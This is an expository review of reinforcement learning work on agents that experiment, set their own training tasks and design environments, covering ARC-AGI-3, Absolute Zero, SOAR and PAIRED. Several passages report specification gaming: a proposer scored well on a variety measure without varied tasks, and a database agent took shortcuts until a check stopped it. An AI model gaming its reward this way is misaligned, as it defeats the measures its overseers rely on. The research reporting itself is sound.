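A log of another agent's actions doesn't come with this guarantee. In the corridor from earlier, the right-hand room gives a reward of 10 one time in five. Suppose an older robot had a microphone and could hear a hum whenever the room was about to give the reward, so it went right only then. Every trip to the right in its log earned 10, but the log leaves out the hum. A new robot without a microphone would learn from the log that the right-hand room always gives 10, then go there and get 2 on average. Doctors' records can have the same problem. If doctors give a drug mostly to patients who look very ill but don't record how ill they looked, the drug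 may appear to do harm.

### Learning to experiment from rewards

An agent can learn to experiment without computing information gain. *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Denil, Agrawal et al., 2016) put agents in simulated environments where they could not find the answer just by looking. In one, Which is Heavier, the agent has to find the heaviest of four blocks. The blocks are the same size, but their masses change at random from episode to episode. At each step, the agent either applies a fixed vertical force to one block and watches it move, or names the heaviest block, which ends the episode. The reward is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong answer or for none within 100 steps.

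The agent therefore decides when it has enough evidence. Later rewards are discounted, so a correct answer that comes ten steps later is worth about 60% as much with γ = 0.95 and about 90% as much with γ = 0.99.

The agents' strategies depended on how hard the problem was. When one block was usually much heavier than the others, agents answered as soon as they found a heavy one, which takes two pushes on average. When the masses tended to be closer, they mostly made at least four pushes before answering, enough to try every block. A single trained agent also tended to take longer in episodes where the two heaviest blocks had nearly equal masses, though this varied a lot.

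In a second environment, Towers, invisible bonds hold some of five stacked blocks together, and the agent has to knock the tower over to find out how many separate pieces it contains. Agents learned to do this almost perfectly. Denil and colleagues then shortened the time between actions, to as little as a tenth of its length in training. Over most of that range, the agent still took about the same number of seconds per episode, and so took many more actions. It had therefore learned to wait for the tower to fall apart instead of counting a fixed number of steps.

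The team tested whether the choice of pushes mattered by replacing the agent's pushes with random ones, while still letting it decide when to stop and what to answer. Accuracy fell in both environments. Part of the drop may have another cause, because the agent had learned to interpret the results of its own pushes and random ones may have produced results it had rarely seen.

Dasgupta and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate agent under random interventions, in a more abstract environment. Each episode uses a new causal network of five variables. Every possible link has a strength of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 59,049 possible networks. One variable stays hidden and can act as a confounder. The agent has four steps in which to set a visible variable to 5 and observe how the other visible variables change. The environment then sets one visible variable to −5, and the agent picks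 a variable and receives its value as the reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average.

The agent learns in two loops. In the outer loop, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a recurrent neural network (one that carries information from step to step) over a huge number of episodes. This trains the neural network to carry out the inner loop, in which it learns about one causal network within a single episode. The inner loop changes only the neural network's internal activity, so it still works when the weights are frozen. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*. Dasgupta and colleagues froze the weights and then tested the agent on 408 causal networks not used in training.

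They compared this agent with one that could select a variable and see cases where it happened to equal 5, but could not set it. The agent that intervened was only slightly ahead overall (p = 0.06), but clearly ahead when the hidden variable confounded the one in the question (p = 0.00001). Causal theory predicts this pattern. The agent that only observed still earned more than the best possible strategy that used only correlations, so it had learned something like the second formula above.

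Agents that chose their interventions also did better than agents given random ones. Dasgupta and colleagues call those choices "tailored", which may be too generous. A fixed habit of setting each variable once would also beat random choice, because four random picks from four variables cover all of them only 9% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the agents had such a habit or responded to earlier results.

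### Learning to experiment without acting

These agents learned to experiment by acting, which might mean that passive learners can't. Judea Pearl, one of the founders of modern causal inference, has argued that a system stays at the level of association if it only optimises some property of observed data. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests how far this holds by training agents purely through imitation. During training, the agent only predicts an expert's next action in a record of the expert's actions, and takes no actions of its own.

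The expert tests each of five variables, A to E, works out the causal network from the results, and then takes the action that will raise a target variable the most. The training data left out every network in which D influences E, even indirectly. The agent then had to act in networks where E depended most strongly on D. It tested the variables, used the link it had never seen in training, and earned close to the optimal reward. Its actions matched the optimal strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the target its highest value.

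In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the rest alone, even for combinations missing from its training data.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It received descriptions of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these properties determined which object earned a reward, and the model could find out which by changing an object's features. The prompt contained four worked examples, and in each of them the property that mattered was one of the same two. The model could then handle episodes where the third property mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

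So an agent can learn how to experiment without acting, at least in simple settings. Pearl's argument still holds in a narrower form, because the expert's records contained interventions and their results, not just observations. Someone had to carry out those interventions before the agent could learn from them. The agent also had to intervene during the test, because it could not work out a new network's structure just by watching.

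The method also depends on a suitable expert. The expert with five variables used only what its tests had revealed, and the agent saw the same results. An expert like the robot with the microphone would be harder to imitate. Lampinen and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Ortega and colleagues, who concluded that demonstrations are generally not enough in such cases without assumptions about the confounder. Lampinen and colleagues also expect active training to usually produce more robust strategies than imitation alone. They tested only small networks without feedback loops.

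### ARC-AGI-3

Today's language models have read about experiments, and many have also been trained with reinforcement learning. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether they can investigate unfamiliar games. The player has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark has 135 environments, and people with no instructions or prior knowledge solved all of them.

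The scoring penalises trial and error. The score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1, where the human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If the human needed 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score, so a system benefits from thinking for a long time about which action will be most informative.

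At the launch, the highest score among leading models was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions on 3 September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules, in a shorthand it had devised, and used them to keep track of the game and plan its actions. The Duck, a much smaller system by Tufa Labs, won the first prize for open-source entries in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). It works in a similar cycle, turning the game state into Python variables, reasoning about them, running code, taking an action and looking at the result.

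Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays a game, as do those of Dasgupta and colleagues' network, and it keeps what it discovers in its notes and the text it is working from. The game's designers set the goal that Astra has to discover.

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9%, on the same day. The model was the same, but it ran in a different *harness*, the software around a model that controls what the model remembers from one request to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

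The dispute began in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed long conversations, the model scored 38.3%. ARC Prize defended a uniform set-up as the fair way to compare models. Its co-founder François Chollet then accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

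Chollet's distinction seems right. Opus 4.6 once scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness built by hand for that game, but the same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. People had already worked out how the known game worked. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning gives it no new information about the game, but without that reasoning it can lose track of which hypotheses it has ruled out. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% on the standard harness and 98.4% on the Provider Adapter. These results suggest that retained reasoning accounted for most of the difference. The standard score is still better for comparing companies' models, but the higher score is probably closer to what Astra can discover when it remembers its own work.

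It is harder to tell how much of the score comes from experimenting and how much from familiarity with this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them by experimenting in that puzzle. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out six months after the benchmark.

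### Laboratories that choose their next experiment

Experiments in games take almost no time or money. In an *autonomous laboratory*, robots carry out physical experiments and an algorithm chooses the next one based on the results so far. Agents would need something like this for Silver and Sutton's predictions about materials science and medicine to come true. In most of these laboratories, the algorithm searches a range of recipes that people have already defined, such as different amounts of the same ten ingredients.

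The usual method is *Bayesian optimisation*. A statistical model predicts the result μ(x) of each possible recipe x, along with its uncertainty σ(x). The algorithm then selects the recipe with the highest value of a formula such as μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ is a constant that people set. The κσ(x) term resembles the bonus that exploring agents receive for rarely tried actions. The aim is to find a good recipe, which the algorithm may do without learning why it works.

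*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved around an ordinary laboratory, mixing and testing catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, guided by Bayesian optimisation over ten variables, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. The researchers chose the variables and made hydrogen production the measure of success.

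Reinforcement learning is much less common in this role, largely because it needs so many trials. Dasgupta and colleagues trained their agent for 10 million steps. The Liverpool robot, at 86 experiments a day, would take more than 300 years to run that many experiments. Researchers can train an agent in a simulator first, but only if they already have one that models the chemistry well enough.

Language models can also choose experiments, and they start with knowledge from the scientific literature. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which makes proteins without living cells. Over more than 36,000 reactions, the system found mixtures that cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. People had chosen the protein and set the goal of reducing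 its cost per gram.

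## Can an agent set its own training tasks?

An agent that chooses its own experiments may still be working on a task that people set, as GPT-5 was. It could also choose what to practise. In the simplest case, the environment stays fixed and the agent chooses the goal.

### Goals within a given environment

A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), takes a goal g as input along with the state s. For a robot on a 20-by-20 grid, g could be any of the 400 squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching g and 0 otherwise. The robot can set itself a new task by picking a new g.

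At first, most attempts to reach a distant square fail and earn no reward. *Hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, makes these failures useful. Suppose the robot sets out for square (17, 4) and ends up at (3, 12). The learner stores the record twice, once with the original goal and a reward of 0, and once with (3, 12) as the goal and a reward of 1. The second version is valid training data because the goal doesn't affect where the robot's actions take it.

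Relabelling can mislead the learner when chance decides the outcome. In the corridor, the right-hand room gives a reward of 10 one time in five. If the goals are "receive 10" and "receive nothing", the learner relabels each visit to that room with the goal it achieved, so going right never fails in the records labelled "receive 10".

Relabelling uses whatever states the agent happens to reach. In *asymmetric self-play*, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2017, one agent sets tasks on purpose for another. In one version, the task-setter acts for a while and stops, the environment resets, and the solver has to reach the state where the task-setter stopped. The solver loses reward for every step it takes. The task-setter receives

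R = c · max(0, t_solver − t_setter)

where each t is a number of steps and c is a constant. If the task-setter takes 5 steps and the solver takes 12, the task-setter earns 7c. Once the solver also manages it in 5, the task earns nothing, so the task-setter has to find another. Its own steps reduce its reward, which favours the simplest tasks that the solver can't yet do well. It has also just reached the target state itself, so the task is possible, at least if the environment behaves the same way each time.

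Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2013) combines both roles in one system. It searches for a new task together with a change to its own program. The changed program must solve the new task and all the earlier ones, and the old program must have failed at the new task. PowerPlay tries candidates that need little computation first, so it tends to add the easiest task it can't yet solve. The tasks don't have to be useful, so an endless series of slightly longer sums could meet this criterion. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes PowerPlay as a forerunner of the systems in which one language model both writes and solves tasks.

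In board games, an agent can get suitably difficult practice by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from random moves. A copy of the agent is as strong as the agent, so the games stay close as both improve, and nobody has to select practice problems. People still supply the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner. Self-play also does not guarantee progress in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time without getting any better.

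A mathematics problem has no opponent that improves with the learner. Someone or something has to choose problems of the right difficulty.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and receives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of its reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.05 at p = 0.05, and zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds.

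The variance matters because training works by comparing attempts. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the group gives no learning signal. With eight attempts and a success rate of p = 0.05, all eight fail 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. At p = 0.5, the chance that all eight fail or all eight succeed is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove that most existing methods learn nothing from questions that a model always fails or always solves. They add that people put a lot of effort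 into producing new questions of suitable difficulty.

Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets this. If one of eight attempts succeeds, that success gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. A hard task therefore usually gives no signal but occasionally gives a strong one.

But varied rewards don't guarantee that there is anything to learn. If the task is to predict a coin toss, the success rate p stays at 0.5 forever and the variance stays at its maximum. Random static causes a similar problem for curious agents, because they can never learn to predict it. Some systems choose tasks by success rate, which is only a substitute for learning progress. Others measure progress itself, which takes much more computation.

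### A language model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming exercises that it wrote for itself. The same network acts as *proposer* and *solver*, with different instructions for each role. One round works like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier exercises and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
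2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses certain forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output completes the exercise.
3. The system hides one part of the exercise. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that gives a certain output. In a third type, it has to write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs.
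4. The solver attempts the exercise, and Python checks the answer. In the third type, Python also tests the solver's program on examples that the solver has not seen.
5. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives a reward based on the solver's success rate p̂ over several attempts, and training updates the network on both roles.

The proposer's reward is 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875 and four earn only 0.5, but a very hard exercise often produces no successes and so no reward. With eight attempts, the average reward for an exercise whose true success rate is p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.29 at p = 0.05 and 0.50 at p = 0.5, and it peaks at 0.65 when the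 solver succeeds about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.26).

The team started the loop with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and supplied no other exercises. Their main models were two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one general and one specialised in code. The code model's average score over coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. Most of the improvement came in mathematics, where the code model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 without training on any mathematics problems. Models that had trained on curated programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

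The starting model made a large difference. Qwen code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated problems. "Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning stage. The Qwen models had learned from a great deal of text and code before it, and the loop presumably depends on this knowledge to write and solve exercises.

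R-Zero (2025), by Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of the same model and uses one to propose questions and the other to solve them. *π-Play* (2026) describes these roles as an examiner that writes questions with answers and a student that trains on them. R-Zero has no Python to check the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer's reward is based on 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, where p̂ is the share of the solver's attempts that agree with that answer, so it is highest when half of them agree. Disagreement can mean that a question is at the right level, but also that it is badly worded.

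### Paying the proposer for progress

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could write a curriculum for problems it can't solve, and they measured progress directly. In their system, SOAR, one copy of a model acts as teacher and another as student. The teacher writes problems, the student trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the student's improvement on a separate set of hard mathematics problems. According to *GASP* (2026), the teacher receives no other information about this set. A problem about coin tosses would earn no reward, because practising on it wouldn't improve the student.

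The model had failed all 128 attempts at each of the hard problems. It may have been able to solve some with more attempts, but ordinary training would still make almost no progress on them. Sundaram and colleagues got the student learning again by using the teacher's problems as stepping stones. They also report that rewarding measured progress avoided the instability and loss of variety that had affected earlier systems. The student's learning depended more on whether a problem was clear and well structured than on whether the teacher's answer was correct. This suggests that a model can write useful practice problems without first being able to solve the hard ones.

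Measuring progress takes a lot of computation, because the student has to train before the teacher can receive a reward. In *CompassPlay*'s (2026) version of SOAR, which differs from the original in five ways, each update of the teacher took 16 training runs of the student and 17 evaluations on the hard problems. This produced at most four different reward values for 256 proposed problems, because the 64 problems in each group shared a reward. According to *GASP*, SOAR's reward can also be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. Absolute Zero's formula needs only a few attempts at each exercise, but it doesn't distinguish useful exercises from merely difficult ones.

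### Finding tasks in software

A model can write a programming exercise without looking at anything. It can't do that for an unfamiliar application, because it may not know which buttons exist or what the files contain. Mai, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CuES*, start from software that has rules but no tasks or rewards. Their system works in five stages:

1. It extracts a list of concepts, such as tools and permitted actions, from a description of the software.
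2. A language model explores the software, with a preference for actions that it has not yet tried in similar situations.
3. The system cuts the record into short stretches and writes a goal that each stretch would achieve.
4. An agent attempts each goal again, and a judge model discards the goals that fail.
5. The system rewrites the remaining goals with more or fewer hints, to vary their difficulty.

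The third stage resembles hindsight relabelling, because the system acts first and then decides what goal the actions achieved. The resulting task may not be usable. In the default setting, 62% of the candidates passed the fourth stage in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, but only 17% did in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Training on these tasks raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's scores from 14% to 45% on AppWorld, from 24% to 64% on WebShop and from 32% to 44% on a test of calling software functions over several turns. The results tables compare it with models that had not trained on these tasks, so they don't show whether training on generated tasks works better than training on human-written ones. Another Alibaba model, Qwen-Plus, wrote the tasks, so the trained model did not set its own.

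CuES generates its tasks before training. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes ACuRL, a system that keeps adjusting its tasks as training proceeds. An agent that operates a computer through its screen first explores a program, including documents and emails that the researchers collected from the web. GPT-5 then writes 256 tasks based on what the agent encountered. After a round of training, the system measures the agent's success rate on each task, and GPT-5 writes the next set. It makes easy tasks longer or more complicated, varies the details of medium ones, and breaks hard ones into smaller tasks.

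A second model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether each attempt succeeded. It agreed with human judges on about 94% of 288 attempts. Across six programs, the agents' success rates on the program they practised rose by 3 to 29 percentage points. In the slide-making program LibreOffice Impress, one agent's rate rose from 31.1% to 40.7% over three rounds.

Xue and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered in Impress:

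| Training tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks each round, adjusted to the agent | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| New tasks each round, not adjusted | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| The first round's tasks throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

The last row supports Silver and Sutton's claim that a learner quickly outgrows a static supply of data. Here, that took only one round of 75 training steps. The evidence for adjusting difficulty is weaker. The adjusted tasks were already 4.4 points ahead after the first round, apparently before the system had any feedback to adjust them with, and their lead was about the same at the end. The lead may therefore come from another difference between the two ways of generating tasks.

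GPT-5, which set the tasks, is much stronger than the agents being trained, so the word "autonomous" in the title seems to overstate their independence. However, Xue and colleagues also report substantial gains when Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two models they trained, wrote the tasks instead.

In all of these systems, people supplied at least part of what makes something a task:

| System | Starting model | What checks success | Task format | Rule for choosing tasks |
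|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric self-play | Untrained networks | Comparison with the target state | A state the task-setter has reached | Solver's steps minus task-setter's steps |
| AlphaZero | An untrained network | The rules of the game | A game against itself | None: the opponent improves with the agent |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 | Python | A program, input and output, with one part hidden | 1 − p̂, or 0 if all or none succeed |
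| R-Zero | Two copies of a pretrained model | The solver's most common answer | A question with an answer | Closeness of p̂ to one half |
| SOAR | Copies of a pretrained model | Known answers to the hard problems | A mathematics problem | Improvement on the hard problems |
| CuES | Pretrained Qwen2.5, with Qwen-Plus as task-writer | A judge model with a recorded solution | A goal in words and a list of actions | Untried actions, then a confidence threshold |
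| ACuRL | Pretrained UI-TARS or Qwen3-VL, with GPT-5 as task-writer | GPT-5-mini | An instruction for using a program | Two thresholds on the success rate |

Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* that many automatic curricula depend on environments that also have a ready-made order of difficulty, such as mazes that get harder as a program adds obstacles.

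### Collapse into near-duplicates

The main objection to self-written tasks is that a proposer and solver made from the same model have the same knowledge, so the proposer can't base a task on a fact or technique that the solver lacks. Liu, Yu and colleagues call this *information symmetry*. They cite a 2025 study of self-play by Chae, Alam and Rastogi for the view that this symmetry limits what a model can learn from self-play and tends to amplify the model's errors.

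The objection seems too strong as a claim about difficulty, because a model can write problems it can't solve. For example, it can choose two large primes, have Python multiply them, and ask for the factors of the result. Those factors may be far too hard for the model to find. In Absolute Zero's input-finding exercises, Python similarly runs a program to get its output, and the solver has to work backwards to an input. SOAR's teacher also wrote useful problems without first being able to solve the hard ones. The objection is stronger when it concerns subject matter. Python can show a model what a program outputs, but it can't supply a missing fact about chemistry or suggest a kind of problem the model would never have thought to write.

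Experiments also show that proposers can repeat themselves. In SPADE, a language model writes whole training environments, normally after reading a passage from a collection of documents. When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the documents, the model at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Their variety score, which estimates how many items in a set are effectively different, was about 4 per 100 without the documents and 68 per 100 with them. They also cite a 2026 study by Ivison, in which a proposer without outside material converged on a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewarding the proposer for variety didn't solve the problem, because it learned to score well on the measure without producing varied tasks.

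The cause is probably the same as when training on verifiable rewards makes a model's answers less varied, except that rare kinds of task disappear instead of rare solutions. When the solver masters a task, the proposer's reward falls, which should push the proposer towards new kinds of task. But the easiest change may be a small one to the same task, such as a longer list or one more loop.

A short experiment can miss this problem. Without documents, SPADE's solver improved at first, but its scores peaked at around step 111 of 400. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains a proposer and solver on using software tools, reports that smaller models often stop improving within a few rounds. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on tasks like those it had practised, while the larger models were still improving after 200 steps. Larger models may also run out of new tasks, but take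 longer to do so.

### Bringing in something from outside

The most direct remedy is to give the proposer outside text. SPICE (2025), by Bo Liu and colleagues, has the proposer write a question from a document that the solver can't see. The two roles then have different information even if they share a network. The answer comes from the document, and the proposer gets the highest reward for questions that the solver answers correctly about half the time. People supply the pretrained model, the documents, the question format and the reward formula. Dr. Zero (2026) uses a search engine in a similar way. Its proposer writes questions that take several search steps to answer, and training requires no human-written questions or answers. In Ivison's study, giving the proposer outside text worked for longer than any other remedy.

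This brings back human data, although people don't have to turn it into exercises first. That saves considerable work, because there is far more ordinary text than there are good problem sets. But the range of tasks then depends on what people have written about, and Silver and Sutton hoped that learning from experience would remove that limit.

Another remedy is a judge that doesn't change. Bailey and colleagues (2026) added a third model, the *guide*, to a theorem-proving system to score the proposer's conjectures. The guide's weights are frozen, so it can't drift with the other two models as they train. But its standards also stay the same as the solver improves, and the proposer may eventually learn to produce worthless conjectures that the guide overrates. In this system, people supply the guide, the solver's starting model and the formal language that checks the proofs.

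Seed problems give the proposer a direction. SOAR uses them to measure the student's progress. *GASP*, which trains models to write code, also has hard target questions, but it doesn't reward the teacher directly for progress on them. The solver is meant to learn to answer them by working through easier questions first. In both cases, people decide the goal of the training.

The environment can also supply tasks. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind hindsight relabelling to databases. A program strings together random valid operations, runs them and records the result. The agent sees only the result and has to find operations that reproduce it. Many of the tasks are pointless. One, for example, is to pair baseball players' batting records with their fielding records and count the pairs for each number of errors.

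To prevent the agent from simply printing the result, the system also runs its answer on altered copies of the database, with 30% of the rows removed from most tables. When trained without this check, the agent stopped querying the database, and its accuracy on new tasks of this kind fell from 28.1% to 16.8%. Training with the check raised it to 46.1%.

Liu, Gao and colleagues used these tasks as a warm-up before ordinary training on human-written questions. Averaged over different amounts of that training, the warm-up raised accuracy by more than 9% for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. At least for learning to use a database, random tasks with a reliable check helped more than tasks the model had written for the same databases. They were also faster to produce, since a program could generate 1,600 tasks in 20 minutes, compared with over four hours for a language model. People supplied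 the list of operations and the levels of difficulty, but neither people nor a model judged whether individual tasks were worth doing.

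## Can an agent build its own training environments?

A robot that picks a square on a grid and tries to reach it has set its own task, but someone else has decided where the walls are, which doors lock and what happens when the robot pushes a box. An agent that builds its own environment makes those decisions too. In a Markov decision process, a new goal changes only the reward function R, whereas a new environment can also change the states S, the actions A, the transition rule P and the starting distribution ρ.

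This freedom creates a problem that goal-setting mostly avoids. A square the robot has already visited is reachable, but a newly invented building may have no route to the goal, or a bug that opens every door. The program that builds environments for an agent, called a *designer*, has to find ones that work and that the agent can't yet handle but could learn to.

### Obstacle courses that evolve

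Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, asked whether an algorithm could generate problems at the same time as solving them. They tested the idea on two-dimensional obstacle courses for a simulated walker with two legs. POET keeps a collection of courses, each paired with its own agent, and repeats three steps:

1. Copy a course and alter it, for example by widening a gap. Keep the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing agents.
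2. Train each agent on its own course.
3. Try agents on each other's courses, and replace an agent wherever a visitor does better.

The third step lets practice on one course prepare an agent for another, even if nobody could have guessed that the two were related. *Enhanced POET* (2020) compares this to evolution, in which giraffes and caterpillars developed different ways to reach leaves high on a tree. It also acknowledges that the original POET had trouble balancing inventing new challenges with solving them.

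### Why an adversary builds impossible mazes

POET needs fixed limits to identify courses that are too easy or too hard. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a quantity that a designer could maximise instead. They called the general problem *unsupervised environment design*. People supply an environment with some details (θ) left open, and the designer fills them in. In a maze, θ might be the positions of the walls and the goal.

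A designer could choose θ at random, but many random mazes are trivial and others have no solution. It could also try to make the agent fail. If U(π, θ) is the average return of policy π in maze θ, this adversary receives −U(π, θ). Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and anything else earns 0:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
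| Open room | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Winding maze | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary does best by sealing off the goal, which keeps the agent's return at zero, the lowest possible value, whatever the agent does. The agent learns nothing because every attempt gets the same reward.

*Regret* is the difference between the return that was achievable and the return the agent obtained:

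Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where π* is the best policy for that maze. Sealing off the goal reduces both terms to zero, so a designer that maximises regret gains nothing by it. An open room gains nothing either, once the agent can cross it. The highest regret comes from mazes that have a solution the agent hasn't found.

This choice also gives a theoretical guarantee. Suppose that some single policy could solve every solvable maze, and that the designer and the agent reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the designer were still finding mazes with regret above zero, the agent could do better by switching to the policy that solves every solvable maze, so this would not be an equilibrium. The regret must therefore be zero everywhere, so the agent solves every solvable maze. The guarantee does not ensure that training reaches an equilibrium.

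In practice nobody knows π* for a new maze. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return in place of the best possible return. If the antagonist succeeds 90% of the time and the main agent 20%, the estimated regret is 0.7. The designer gets a reward only if the antagonist succeeds, which keeps the mazes feasible. As the main agent masters simple mazes, the designer has to build more complex ones. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned more complex behaviour and coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or purely adversarial mazes.

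### Estimating regret

PAIRED underestimates regret when the antagonist falls short of the best possible return. If the best possible return in some environment is 10, the antagonist gets 4 and the main agent gets 3, PAIRED estimates a regret of 1 when the true figure is 7. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a remedy, a 2022 method called FARR that trains a new policy to solve each environment it evaluates. This takes so much computation that a designer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between good estimates and many environments.

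Other methods generate mazes at random instead of training a designer. They score the mazes with a rough estimate of regret and let the agent practise repeatedly on the highest-scoring ones. One such method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to high-scoring mazes to try to find better ones. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods have generally beaten trained designers, which tend to produce mazes with too little variety.

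They work less well when difficulty comes in sudden steps. Mead and colleagues give the example of a maze with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. It learns to use keys only from the few mazes where the door blocks the only route. A common score called MaxMC compares the highest return so far in a maze with the agent's value estimates. This score depends on the agent making at least one good attempt, which may never happen in a very hard maze.

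Mead and colleagues propose a score, Maximised Negative Advantage, based on promising moments within an attempt. Suppose the agent's value estimate is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.8 when it picks up the key by chance, and drops to 0.1 after it wanders off. If the environment is deterministic and the estimates are accurate, a policy that repeated the moves up to the key and then acted as the agent normally does would get 0.8. The best possible return is therefore at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.5. The full score averages gaps of this kind over the attempt.

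Value estimates can be too high, however, so an impossible maze might get a good score. The team therefore gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. This brings back part of the problem with MaxMC, because a maze that is merely too hard for now gets the same score as one with a sealed goal.

The same team also trained a designer that adds each part of a maze only when that part comes into the agent's view. The designer can then receive a separate reward for each part instead of one for the whole maze. In mazes with keys, this method beat all the others they tested, and its lead widened as the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21. Training took about four times as long. Mead and colleagues describe the environments used in this field as toys and expect the method to be harder to apply in 3D games or robotics.

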